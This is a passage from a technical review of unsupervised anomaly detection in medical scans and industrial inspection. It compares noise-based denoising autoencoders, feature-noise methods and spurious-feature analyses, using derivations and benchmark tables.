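Coarse, blotchy noise probably works better than pixelwise noise because it changes the average brightness of whole patches, as a lesion does. Take a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13 mm across, and suppose a lesion raises its brightness by 0.2. Pixelwise noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 mostly cancels over the 64 pixels and shifts the patch's average by only about 0.2/√64 = 0.025. A network trained on this noise therefore learns to preserve patch averages, and at test time it reproduces the lesion. Coarse noise moves neighbouring pixels together and shifts the patch's average by about 0.1, so the network learns to correct smooth changes of this size using the surroundings. Because coarse noise hardly alters the difference between adjacent pixels, the network can still pass edges and folds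 through almost unchanged.

Each sequence gets its own noise, so a blotch in FLAIR has no counterpart in the other three images, and the network can use those images to correct it, as in the linear case with two modalities. But a tumour can change several sequences at once. Kascenas and colleagues did not compare separate noise with one pattern shared by all four sequences, so it is unknown how much the multimodal input contributes.

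### Results on MRI and CT

The MRI data came from BraTS 2021, a collection of brain tumour scans from many institutions. Kascenas and colleagues assigned 938 patients to training, 62 to validation and 251 to testing. All of them had tumours, so the "healthy" training slices were those with no pixels labelled as tumour.

The head CT data came from 16,559 scans of stroke patients at hospitals around Glasgow. The researchers used a language-processing model to identify normal scans from their radiology reports, and further filtering left 804 for training. The patients' average age was 72, and few reports were free of any finding, so the researchers accepted brain shrinkage, calcification and small-vessel disease as normal for that age. This limits what the detector can find, because a network trained on shrunken brains would not be expected to flag shrinkage. Of the 114 test scans, 104 showed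 bleeding, 23 ischaemia (tissue starved of blood) and 4 a tumour, and some showed more than one. The CT noise started from a 16 × 16 × 16 grid because the network processed whole volumes.

The researchers compared coarse noise with pixelwise Gaussian noise and with simplex noise, a smooth random pattern that mixes coarse and fine variation. Wyatt and colleagues proposed simplex noise in 2022 for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise at many strengths and can build an image in hundreds of small steps. One way to find anomalies with a diffusion model is to add noise to a scan, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. Another is to measure the model's error in predicting the added noise, without rebuilding the scan. The table gives the AUPRC over all test pixels, averaged over three training runs.

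| Data and method | Pixelwise noise | Simplex noise | Coarse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, denoising autoencoder | 0.325 | 0.723 | 0.833 |
| MRI, diffusion, rebuilt scan | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.653 |
| MRI, diffusion, noise prediction | 0.258 | 0.675 | 0.796 |
| CT, denoising autoencoder | 0.233 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| CT, diffusion, rebuilt scan | 0.312 | 0.623 | 0.573 |
| CT, diffusion, noise prediction | 0.098 | 0.432 | 0.629 |

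On MRI, changing only the noise raised the autoencoder's AUPRC from 0.325 to 0.833, a difference many times larger than the variation between training runs. Noise did badly at both extremes of coarseness, where it was either independent in every pixel or a single random number that brightened or darkened the whole slice. The strength of the noise mattered less than its coarseness, and the same settings worked best on MRI and CT. The advantage over simplex noise is less certain, because the researchers tuned the coarseness and strength of their own noise but scaled simplex noise by a fixed factor of 0.2.

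The scores of networks trained on labelled lesions show how much room for improvement remained. A U-Net of the same design, trained on 938 annotated MRI volumes, scored 0.972. On CT, a supervised network scored 0.817, but this is a modest benchmark because the network was trained on only 129 annotated scans.

### Erasing the lesion and keeping the anatomy

The reconstruction has to remove the lesion and keep everything else. A network that changes the scan only a little leaves the lesion in place, while one that changes it a lot also replaces the patient's own pattern of folds with a more typical one, so the folds appear in the residual too.

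In Kascenas and colleagues' reconstructions, the diffusion models tended to erase lesions more thoroughly than the autoencoder did, even when the diffusion models were trained with simplex or pixelwise noise. They also erased fine details such as the brain's folds. The autoencoder with coarse noise did not always remove a lesion completely, but it suppressed lesions and preserved normal anatomy best, which would explain its higher score. This explanation rests on visual inspection of selected slices, and the researchers did not measure erasure and detail separately.

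The same explanation applies to the bottleneck networks. A variational autoencoder, which compresses each slice into 128 numbers and keeps those numbers close to a fixed random distribution, scored 0.555 on MRI. Its score rose to 0.750 when the program adjusted each test image step by step towards a more normal one, but this took about a hundred times as long, whereas the denoising autoencoder needs only a single pass.

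### Brightness as a rival explanation

On MRI, a rule that requires no training came close to the best network. It evens out the distribution of grey levels in the FLAIR image, applies the median filter, and treats brighter pixels as more anomalous. It reached an AUPRC of 0.798, against 0.833 for the network trained with coarse noise, and beat every other unsupervised method in the comparison. A tumour that is bright in FLAIR also produces a large residual whenever the network replaces it with something closer to normal tissue. Much of the network's score may therefore come from tumour brightness rather than from what it learned about healthy anatomy in detail.

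The CT results offer only limited reassurance. Kascenas and colleagues could not apply the brightness rule to CT because fresh blood usually looks bright and ischaemic tissue looks dark. But 104 of the 114 test scans contain bleeding, and they report weaker signals for ischaemia. Separate scores for bleeding and ischaemia would have been more informative than the combined figure.

*MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the brightness comparison as part of a test of thirty methods on seven medical datasets. It used BraTS 2021, with FLAIR alone, to measure how well each method marks tumours. The coarse-noise autoencoder had the highest average precision, 0.755, against 0.630 for raw brightness, 0.534 for a diffusion model with simplex noise and 0.100 for one with pixelwise noise. Its lead over brightness is larger than in the original paper, perhaps because Cai and colleagues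 used the raw pixel values without evening out the grey levels. The method can also do well with one sequence instead of four.

The results on the removal test are mixed. Kascenas and colleagues named no spurious feature, so they could not check whether one became harder to recover or lost influence. Judging by eye, normal anatomy survived. The comparison of noise types is sound because the architecture and data stayed the same, but it tests only the shape of the noise and includes no U-Net trained without noise. Coarse noise demonstrably made lesions stand out more in the residual, most likely by stopping the network from taking the shortcut of copying them. The choice of test data favours brightness, but the network did not learn brightness as a shortcut correlation, because it never saw a labelled lesion.

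Cai and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of whether corruption helps. They trained the same small autoencoder, with a bottleneck of 16 numbers, once on intact images and once on images with a blanked patch of 10 × 10 pixels. Blanking changed the image-level AUROC by less than one percentage point on all seven datasets, and average precision on tumour pixels was 0.286 with blanking and 0.332 without. A tight bottleneck may already prevent most of the copying that noise would otherwise prevent. The coarse-noise autoencoder scored much higher, but it also differs from this small network in architecture and image size, so the gap can't be attributed to noise alone.

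The same paper shows how a detector can score well for the wrong reason. In Hyper-Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, the normal images have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal ones have a black thumbnail or none. A plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.995 on this dataset. The researchers excluded it from their benchmark because the corner alone is enough to tell most of the normal and abnormal images apart.

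### What the bright spheres can show

Since coarse noise has a characteristic size, it might help only with lesions of that size. Kascenas and colleagues tested this by adding artificial spheres, 5 to 50 mm in diameter, at random places inside the brain in head CT scans and doubling the brightness of the tissue within them. They compared networks trained with noise of different coarseness. The 16 × 16 × 16 grid worked best across the range of diameters, and no other grid did better at any particular size.

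This is good evidence that the noise need not match the size of the lesion. It does not show the same for other properties, because every sphere was bright, sharply bounded and round. Doubling the brightness is also a large change that a simple threshold might well detect. Testing whether the network detects abnormal tissue in general would require darkening the spheres, changing their brightness by only a few per cent, or replacing their texture while keeping their average brightness the same.

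### Lesions that are not bright

In *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on T1 images. They added artificial anomalies to scans of healthy brains, using either shapes of different intensity or patches copied from elsewhere in the image, which change the texture. The denoising autoencoder's AUPRC was 0.579 for the intensity changes and 0.301 for the texture changes. According to the paper, it removes structures that resemble its training noise but misses other patterns. It still scored higher than the three other existing autoencoders on both kinds of anomaly.

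On real scans with 171 marked abnormalities of 13 types, the researchers set each method's threshold to give no more than 5% false positives on normal scans. They counted an abnormality as found if the method flagged at least a tenth of the pixels in the box around it. The denoising autoencoder found 90, or 53%. It found only 31% of the enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled cavities inside the brain), which are abnormal in size and shape but contain fluid of normal brightness. For abnormalities that affect the whole image, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.582, not far above chance.

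Bercea and colleagues' own method, the reversed autoencoder, found 147 of the 171, including every enlarged ventricle. It trains its encoder and decoder against each other and penalises differences between the internal features of the input and those of its reconstruction, without adding this kind of noise. The comparison is limited because Bercea and colleagues ran it themselves, on one sequence instead of four, with about 700 training slices. Still, the result shows that the same images contained enough information to detect every enlarged ventricle.

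Stroke lesions are also hard to detect. *Deep Generative Models in the Real-World* (2018) describes the lesions in ATLAS, a collection of T1 scans from stroke patients, as darker regions that resemble normal structures, so identifying them requires using their location. In *Ensembled Cold-Diffusion Restorations for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024), four methods that compare features from pretrained networks score at most 0.22 on ATLAS, compared with up to 0.52 for tumours on T2 scans.

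Different diseases could account for part of that gap, but BraTS allows a fairer comparison because it has T1 and T2 images of the same patients' tumours, which differ only in contrast. *A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) quotes the results of DISYREv2, a recent method that learns to undo synthetic anomalies. Its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the flagged area and the true lesion on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 on BraTS T2, 0.51 on BraTS T1 and 0.45 on ATLAS.

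For this reason, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, left FLAIR out of their comparison of 13 methods. They argued that most anomalies look bright on FLAIR, so testing on it measures only the ability to find white objects. Their comparison included the denoising autoencoder, but they concluded that methods using features from pretrained networks were the new state of the art. *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* (2026) still describes abnormal brain images as differing from normal ones mostly in intensity.

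### Scans from other hospitals

Kascenas and colleagues split BraTS at random, so their training and test patients came from the same pool of hospitals and scanners. Their experiment therefore didn't test whether a network would flag scans from an unfamiliar scanner as diseased. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, also criticise using lesion-free slices from patients as healthy examples, because the rest of a brain with a lesion may not look healthy either.

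The study trained eight methods on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people from six scanners, and tested them on tumours, stroke, multiple sclerosis and white-matter lesions. To separate the effect of the scanner from that of lesion size, it divided the ATLAS patients into those scanned on machines from the training set and those scanned on others, then compared groups with similar amounts of damaged tissue. Most methods that reconstruct the image did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners when the lesions were large. Methods that compare pretrained features mostly performed similarly across scanners, though they were weak on small lesions.

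The benchmark also examined age and sex in healthy people, and every method raised more false alarms for older people and for men. This measured the influence of known features on the output, which the original coarse-noise experiments did not. One method, ANDi, is a diffusion model trained with Gaussian noise at several spatial scales, which is closely related to coarse noise. It came second overall, but its score still depended on the scanner, and its false alarms still depended on age and sex. The benchmark did not test ANDi with plain noise, so it is unclear whether the multi-scale noise reduced or increased these influences.

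An autoencoder's representations can also retain information about the scanner. When Bercea and colleagues plotted the representations from their reversed autoencoder, the scans formed two clusters, one for each scanner, with healthy and diseased brains close together in each. A score computed from such representations would separate scanners more easily than it would separate healthy from diseased brains. Their network is not a denoising autoencoder, but the same plot would be an easy first check for scanner information in one.

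Frotscher and colleagues did not test the original coarse-noise autoencoder, so how it compares with the newest methods is unknown. It still ranked first for marking tumours on FLAIR in Cai and colleagues' comparison, the final version of which appeared in 2025. On whole-image detection, it beat the small plain autoencoder on chest X-rays (AUROC 0.861 against 0.675 on one set) but did worse on glaucoma (0.716 against 0.790) and skin lesions. It remains a fast and strong baseline for bright lesions, but a poor choice for detecting shrinkage or subtle ischaemia, or for a general search for disease.

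Research on the shape of the noise has moved towards imitating lesions. Disyre, which came first in Frotscher and colleagues' benchmark, draws a random three-dimensional shape, fills it with texture from another scan, changes the brightness of one type of tissue inside it, and trains a network to restore the original. This imitates dark lesions and changes in texture better than blotches of random brightness do, but it assumes more about what a lesion looks like. Even so, average Dice scores in the benchmark ranged from only about 0.03 to 0.65, depending on the method and the type of lesion. Cutting the training set to 3% of its size made almost no difference for most methods, so collecting more healthy scans is unlikely to raise these scores much.

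## Industrial inspection: noise that stops a network copying defects

Kascenas and colleagues added noise to the pixels of a brain scan. Many systems for inspecting manufactured products work on features instead of pixels. A large network, pretrained on everyday photographs, turns each small region of the image into a list of several hundred numbers, which are the features. A smaller network, trained only on normal products, learns to reconstruct these lists. Adding noise to the features during training can improve detection considerably, because it stops the smaller network from copying defects. The detector may still depend on irrelevant details such as the background.

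### Why a capable network rebuilds defects

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* explains copying with a network of a single layer. The layer multiplies the features $x$ of a normal image by a matrix $w$ and adds a vector $b$:

$$y = xw + b$$

Training pushes $y$ towards $x$, and the simplest way to make them equal is to set $w$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to zero. This solution contains no information about normal products, so it reproduces defects as accurately as normal features. A convolutional layer can do the same by setting every kernel weight except the central one to zero. An attention layer, which computes each output as a weighted average over all positions in the image, can copy its input by giving all the weight to the position it is rebuilding.

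The copying problem gets worse as the training data become more varied. The UniAD paper compares the same simple network trained on one MVTec AD product at a time and on all 15 together. Detection kept improving as the loss fell when the network was trained on one product. Training on all 15 brought the loss even lower, but detection was much worse. *Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as over-generalisation, in which a network that has learned to rebuild many kinds of normal surface can also rebuild surfaces it has never seen, including damaged ones.

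### Noise on internal features

UniAD first compresses the features of each region to a list $f$ of $C$ numbers. During training, it adds Gaussian noise to this list with a fixed probability, and the network has to reconstruct the clean features. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\alpha \, \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{C}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A typical number in the list has size $\lVert f \rVert / \sqrt{C}$, so the noise is $\alpha/\sqrt{C}$ times as large as the signal. With 256 numbers and $\alpha = 16$, for example, the two would be equally strong. Scaling the noise in this way keeps its relative strength the same in regions with large and small feature values.

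UniAD raised image-level AUROC on the 15 products from 88.1%, the best earlier result, to 96.5%. This gain does not isolate the effect of the noise, because UniAD also prevents each position from attending to itself and its neighbours, and feeds learned vectors into every decoder layer. Removing those vectors from an ordinary transformer lowered its AUROC by 18.1 percentage points.

Dinomaly replaces Gaussian noise with dropout. Its frozen encoder is a transformer with 12 layers, and a small bottleneck network combines the outputs of the middle eight. A decoder then has to rebuild the encoder's features. *Pro-AD* (2025), which adopts this bottleneck, writes it as two steps:

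$$\hat{Q} = \text{Dropout}(\text{GELU}(W_1 F + b_1)), \qquad Q = \text{Dropout}(W_2 \hat{Q} + b_2)$$

Here $F$ holds the encoder's features, $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned weights, and GELU is a standard nonlinearity. Dropout gives the decoder an incomplete description of a normal product, so the decoder has to fill in the rest. Guo and colleagues prefer dropout to synthetic defects because it requires no assumptions about what a defect looks like.

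*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), which describes the successor system, argues that dropout forces the bottleneck to store normal patterns redundantly, so they can survive the loss of some units. Unfamiliar patterns lack this redundancy. This agrees with the linear analysis of masking, where a pattern spread over many pixels survived better than one confined to a single pixel. But the same reasoning suggests that dropout would also preserve a spurious feature such as belt colour if it varied in training, because belt colour affects many units at once.

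A single Dinomaly network reaches an image-level AUROC of 99.6% on the 15 MVTec AD products. Its pixel-level average precision is 69.3%, compared with 43.4% for UniAD. On Real-IAD, a larger dataset of 30 products, its image-level AUROC is only 89.3%. As with UniAD, these scores do not isolate the effect of the noise, because Dinomaly also uses a stronger encoder, a looser reconstruction loss, and a type of attention that spreads over the whole image instead of concentrating on one region.

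### How much feature noise contributes

A cleaner measurement comes from Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Guided Perturbation for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection*. They trained a four-layer decoder to rebuild the features of a frozen encoder, and varied only the noise. One version used ordinary Gaussian noise. Another made the noise stronger in the parts of the image that the networks' attention layers weighted most heavily:

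$$F' = F + \mathcal{E} \odot (\alpha(t) A + \beta)$$

Here $F$ holds the clean features, $\mathcal{E}$ is Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The attention mask $A$ has values from 0 to 1 and combines attention from the encoder with attention from a slowly updated copy of the decoder. The factor $\alpha(t)$ grows during training, and $\beta$ sets a minimum noise level for the whole image. The part of the system that produces the mask is needed only during training.

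The table gives image-level and pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD, with one network for all 15 products.

| Where the noise enters | Random noise, image / pixel | Attention-guided noise, image / pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90.5% / 95.5% | – |
| Image only | 90.7% / 95.5% | 91.9% / 96.0% |
| Features only | 98.0% / 97.7% | 98.3% / 97.7% |
| Image and features | 97.7% / 97.8% | 98.7% / 98.0% |

Random noise on the features accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the detector rates a normal image as more anomalous than a defective one in 9.5% of pairs. Adding it reduces this to 2.0%, and attention guidance lowers it to 1.3%. Random noise on the image makes almost no difference, perhaps because the encoder summarises patches of 16 × 16 pixels, over which independent pixel noise largely averages out. Pixelwise noise had the same weakness on brain scans.

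Huang and colleagues argue that random noise makes a network overfit to irrelevant backgrounds, especially when the product is small, like a screw. Attention guidance is meant to prevent this by directing more noise at the product. The ablation supports the claim that guidance improves detection, but does not measure how much the network depends on the background. According to the linear analysis, weaker noise on the background should make the network reproduce the background more faithfully. That would keep the background out of the residual without removing it from the representation.

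### Synthetic defects with preserved noise

In *Noise & Pattern*, Bauer and Müller (2025) corrupt image pixels to look like real defects, then add Gaussian noise that the network must preserve rather than remove. Their method targets damage such as scratches, dents and contamination, but does not cover logical errors such as a package with the wrong number of parts.

To make a synthetic defect, the program distorts an ellipse into an irregular shape, adds thin curves, and fills the shape and curves with a texture from a public collection of photographs. It then pastes this patch onto the image of a normal product. The network has to reconstruct the area behind an opaque patch from its surroundings, but some patches are partly transparent, so it can also use what shows through. The patches cover only part of the image because, according to Bauer and Müller, corrupting the whole image tends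 to blur the reconstruction even where there is no defect.

The shape of the patches matters. Networks trained without thin curves did not completely remove thin defects, and adding the curves substantially improved accuracy for several products. In the head CT experiment, by contrast, one coarseness of noise worked best for spheres of every size. Synthetic defects may therefore need to resemble real defects more closely than coarse noise needs to resemble anomalies, although the spheres varied only in size.

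Write $x$ for the normal image, $\hat{x}$ for the image with synthetic defects, and $\epsilon$ for the Gaussian noise. Leaving aside separate weights for errors inside and outside the patches, the loss is

$$\lVert f(\hat{x} + \epsilon) - (x + \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

The same Gaussian noise appears in the input and the target, so the network has to erase the synthetic defect patches and reproduce the noise exactly. It is therefore a denoising autoencoder only with respect to the patches.

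The network is a U-Net with dilated convolutions in its bottleneck, which skip pixels to cover a wider area. Bauer and Müller train a separate network for each product, at 512 × 512 pixels for textures such as carpet and 256 × 256 for objects such as screws. At test time, they compare the input with the reconstruction pixel by pixel and smooth the resulting map. They then sum the map's values to score the whole image.

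### Removing noise and preserving noise

We can see the effect of preserving the noise by comparing the errors for a clean target $x$ and a noisy target $x + \epsilon$. Let $r = f(\hat{x}) - x$ be the network's error without Gaussian noise, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of $f$ at $\hat{x}$. Weak noise changes the output by approximately $J\epsilon$, so the error is approximately $r + J\epsilon$ with the clean target and $r + (J - I)\epsilon$ with the noisy one, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

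The noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel, so the cross terms average out:

$$\text{Removing noise:} \quad \mathbb{E}\lVert r + J\epsilon \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

$$\text{Preserving noise:} \quad \mathbb{E}\lVert r + (J - I)\epsilon \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J - I \rVert_F^2$$

Training the network to remove noise gives the plain Jacobian penalty from the linear case, which pushes the network's sensitivity towards zero. Training it to preserve noise pushes the Jacobian towards the identity, so a small change in one input pixel should cause the same change in the corresponding output pixel and no change elsewhere.

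Keeping the second-order part of the approximation adds the term $\sigma^2 r^\top \Delta f$ to both lines, where $\Delta f$ is the sum of each output's second derivatives. With this term, the second line matches Bauer and Müller's Theorem 1, whose remaining error is of order $\sigma^4$. The extra term is zero if the network is locally linear and small if the error $r$ is small. The theorem applies to smooth networks. Piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations, satisfy the simpler formula only while the noise stays within a single linear piece.

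Expanding the penalty for an image with $d$ pixel values shows what has changed:

$$\lVert J - I \rVert_F^2 = \lVert J \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(J) + d$$

The trace $\text{tr}(J)$ sums how strongly each output pixel responds to its own input pixel. Training a network to preserve noise favors a large trace, and therefore copying, whereas feature noise in UniAD is meant to discourage copying. In Bauer and Müller's method, the synthetic defects have to stop the network from copying real ones, while the Gaussian noise helps it copy normal detail.

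The one-feature linear network makes this division of labour concrete. Suppose the feature has variance $v$ in normal images, the synthetic defects add variance $t$, and the Gaussian noise adds variance $s$, all independently. The best multipliers are

$$w_{\text{remove}} = \frac{v}{v+t+s}, \qquad w_{\text{preserve}} = \frac{v+s}{v+t+s}$$

The fine grain of a metal surface might have $v = 0.25$ and $t = 0.01$, while a scratch that never occurs in normal images might have $v = 0$ and $t = 9$.

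| Gaussian noise | Share of grain kept | Share of scratch kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0 |
| Variance 0.25, removed | 0.49 | 0 |
| Variance 0.25, preserved | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Variance 9, preserved | 0.999 | 0.50 |

If the network removes the noise, it also removes half of the grain, which then appears in the residual and can hide a faint scratch. If it preserves weak noise, it keeps nearly all of the grain and still erases nearly all of the scratch. If it preserves strong noise, it copies half of the scratch into the reconstruction. Without synthetic defects, $t$ is zero and $w_{\text{preserve}}$ is exactly 1, so the network copies everything.

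### Results of preserving the noise

On MVTec AD, Bauer and Müller report an AUROC of 99.9% for images and 99.4% for pixels. The closest competitor in their comparison, GLASS, has 99.9% and 99.3%. They took the competitors' figures from the original publications.

They also trained their networks with and without Gaussian noise. The pixel-level AUROC, averaged over the 15 products, is 99.2% with noise and 98.8% without. The gain ranges from 0.01 percentage points for toothbrushes and zippers to 1.45 for metal nuts. The entry for capsules is inconsistent because it lists scores of 99.18% and 98.09% but an improvement of 0.09 points. If the improvement is correct, the average without noise is 98.9%. With noise, results also varied less between training runs, and the example reconstructions look sharper.

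The improvement is small because the synthetic defects alone already bring the scores close to the maximum. Pixel-level AUROC is also insensitive when defective pixels are rare. The 0.1-point lead over GLASS is too small to rank the two methods, especially since the 99.2% average in the noise comparison is lower than GLASS's score.

A more serious gap is that Bauer and Müller did not train a network with the same noise in the input and a clean target. Their comparison supports adding noise that the network must preserve, but it does not test the theory's main prediction that preserving noise works better than removing it.

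Bauer and Müller report results only with a separate network for each product, so whether their method would work with one network for many products is also uncertain. DRAEM, an earlier method that pastes textures onto normal images, achieves an image-level AUROC of 98.0% with separate networks. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, its score falls to 88.1% when one network handles all 15 products. Bauer and Müller's more varied patches might reduce this drop.

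### Accurate detectors that rely on irrelevant detail

A network that copies its whole input leaves no residual for either a scratch or a change of conveyor belt. Noise that stops the copying can make both appear in the residual, so it can also increase the influence of an irrelevant feature such as the belt. A test set with the same belts as the training set would show only the improvement in finding scratches.

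Kauffmann and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace which details determined the score of their distance-based detector, D2Neighbors. The method works backwards through the calculation and assigns each pixel a share of the score. They also inserted a step that converts the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and back again. This leaves the score unchanged but lets the method assign shares to coarse and fine detail separately.

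Most of the score came from pixels showing the defect, and mainly from detail of medium fineness. But part of it came from very fine detail elsewhere that does not normally indicate a defect, including bottle edges, capsule lettering, specks on pills, wood stripes and toothbrush bristles.

This dependence explains why the detector missed more defects after the researchers switched to a smoother resizing method. The loss of fine detail lowered every image's anomaly score, so more defective products fell below the detection threshold. The effect varied widely between products, with F1 falling from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood but only from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills.

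PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, compares features from a pretrained network with a stored collection of normal features. Its average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its F1 for toothbrushes from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network responds strongly to the bristle pattern, so the thin, bent bristles that count as defects no longer stand out once smoothing has weakened them. UniAD, Dinomaly and the system by Huang and colleagues could have the same weakness, because they also depend on frozen pretrained encoders and noise added after the encoder cannot restore a defect that the encoder has suppressed.

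The remedy was to blur every image slightly, both in training and in use. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the original resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. Blurring passes the removal test better than any of the noise methods above, because the analysis had identified the irrelevant detail, the blur was the only change, and it reduced that detail's influence while the detectors still found the defects. The main limitation is that the experiment covers only five products, chosen because D2Neighbors worked well on them. On other products, the same blur might erase hairline scratches.

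Neither D2Neighbors nor PatchCore uses noise in training, so the study does not show how a noise-trained detector would respond. Bauer and Müller did not run the resizing test on their own networks, although Müller is an author of both papers. Another possible check, used in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, is to measure how well the pixels behind a detector's decision match the defects people marked.

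The derivation gives reason to expect different results from the two kinds of target. A network that learns to remove pixel noise also smooths away fine grain, which then remains in the residual and can affect the score. A network that learns to preserve the noise reproduces the grain, so little of it should remain in the residual. Training Bauer and Müller's network with each target and then changing the resizing method would test this prediction and supply the comparison missing from their ablation.

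## Colour and depth images: filtering spurious features while learning new objects

The inspection systems described so far use noise mainly to stop copying. *Towards an Incremental Unified Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents IB-IUMAD, a system whose stated purpose is to filter out spurious features. It inspects products using a colour image and a depth map, and learns new types of product one after another. It detects defects more accurately than the two systems its designers compared it with. But its loss function does little to make the network discard a background, and the published experiments don't measure whether the network does so.

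### Learning products one after another

A factory that adds hinges to its range of brackets wants to extend its defect detector without storing every old photograph and retraining from scratch. Long and colleagues therefore train one network in steps. In each step, the network sees only the new products and must then find defects in every product learned so far. In their hardest setting, it learns six products together and then four more, one at a time.

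Networks trained in this way tend to lose what they learned earlier, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Long and colleagues measure it by

$$FM = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{o=1}^{N-1} \max_{s \in \{1,\dots,N-1\}} \left( A_{s,o} - A_{N,o} \right)$$

where $A_{s,o}$ is the detection score for product $o$ after step $s$, and $N$ is the number of steps. ($N$ has to include the joint first step, or the formula would divide by zero when there is only one later step.) A product that scores 90% after the first step, 92% after the second and 80% at the end contributes 12 percentage points.

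The shrinkage formula from the linear case shows one way that forgetting can happen. Suppose normal bagels vary in shape along a direction with variance 9. With noise of variance 1, a linear network keeps 90% of that variation. If it then trains on carrots alone, which do not vary along this direction, the multiplier $v/(v+s)$ falls to zero. A normal bagel that deviates by 3 then leaves a residual of 3 instead of 0.3, and looks defective. Without noise, training on carrots would not change the multiplier, because every multiplier gives zero error on a value that is always zero. So in a linear network, the noise that prevents copying also removes the ability to reconstruct variation in earlier products. A deep network may behave differently, but any system that combines noise with step-by-step learning could forget in this way.

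Long and colleagues built on IUF, which was designed for colour images and introduced by Tang, Lu and colleagues in *An Incremental Unified Framework for Small Defect Inspection* (2023). IUF extends UniAD with a classifier that predicts the product type. The classifier's features steer the attention layers, so different products occupy different parts of the representation. IUF also compresses the less important features and restricts weight changes that would affect earlier products.

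Tang and colleagues tested IUF on MVTec AD, training on ten products first and then adding five more one at a time. Image-level forgetting was 21.1 points for UniAD and 3.2 for IUF. Without the part that uses product labels, IUF's forgetting rose to 14.2. Elastic weight consolidation, a general method that resists changes to weights important for earlier tasks, also reduced UniAD's forgetting, to 5.4 points. Because this method does not identify spurious features, a network can forget less without having removed any.

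The experiments with IB-IUMAD use two datasets of paired colour and depth data. One is MVTec 3D-AD, which has 2,656 training and 1,197 test samples. Bergmann, Jin and colleagues created it by scanning ten types of object with an industrial 3D sensor (*The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization*, 2021). Five of the types are foods that vary naturally in shape, such as bagels and potatoes. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022) groups most of the defects into holes, cracks, cuts and contamination.

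*The Eyecandies Dataset for Unsupervised Multimodal Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Bonfiglioli, Toschi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a larger dataset of computer-generated sweets on a conveyor belt, with 10,000 training and 4,000 test images. It includes shiny surfaces and sweets whose shape blocks part of them from view. The training images in both datasets are free of defects.

### From jittered features to a reconstruction

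EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, turns the colour image and the depth map into features. The program then adds feature jitter, a type of noise that UniAD introduced, to make the features of a normal product look abnormal. For each modality, a reconstruction network is designed to restore the normal features.

A second branch, the Mamba decoder, supplies fine detail to the reconstruction networks. Mamba networks scan an image patch by patch and keep a running summary, which takes less computation than comparing every pair of patches. Each decoder block combines such a scan with convolution and attention. The last block also feeds a classifier that predicts a label $Y$. Long and colleagues intend the label to keep the features of different products apart, so that learning a new product does not overwrite old ones.

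The fusion module then joins the colour and depth features from the second stage of reconstruction and, separately, those from the fourth. It links the two resulting sets by cross-attention, in which each position in one set takes a weighted average over the other. Two linear layers, with dropout and a standard nonlinearity, turn the fused features $F$ into filtered features $G$.

Training minimises the sum of four terms, all with equal weight:

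$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{Y}_{\text{colour}}, Y) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{Y}_{\text{depth}}, Y) + \frac{1}{WH} \lVert X_{\text{colour}} - G \rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\left[\, p(Y \mid F) \,\Vert\, p(Y \mid G) \,\right]$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and $\hat{Y}_{\text{colour}}$ and $\hat{Y}_{\text{depth}}$ are the two classifiers' predictions. $X_{\text{colour}}$ contains the original colour features, and $W$ and $H$ are their width and height. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

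The third term compares the output with a clean target, which makes IB-IUMAD a denoising autoencoder for features. The target still contains the background information EfficientNet encoded, so leaving the background out of $G$ increases the loss. Because the target contains no depth features, a dent visible only in the depth map has no residual of its own and can raise the score only by disturbing the reconstruction of the colour features.

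### What the bottleneck loss leaves out

The fourth term is the information bottleneck loss, which Long and colleagues use to filter out redundant features. They start from the full bottleneck objective, which aims to discard information about the input and preserve information about the label, but their loss includes only the second aim.

The network computes $G$ from $F$ alone, so the information that $G$ retains about $F$ splits exactly in two:

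$$I(F;G) = I(G;Y) + I(F;G \mid Y)$$

The term $I(G;Y)$ is what $G$ reveals about the label. The term $I(F;G \mid Y)$ is everything else that $G$ retains, which Long and colleagues treat as redundant. They want to maximise the label information and minimise the redundancy. Since $G$ cannot contain more information about the label than $F$ does, they replace this pair of aims with

$$\min \; I(F;Y) - I(G;Y)$$

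They call the two formulations equivalent, but the new one lacks the redundancy term. *Farewell to Mutual Information* (2021), which they cite for the theory, lists closing this gap and reducing redundancy as separate goals.

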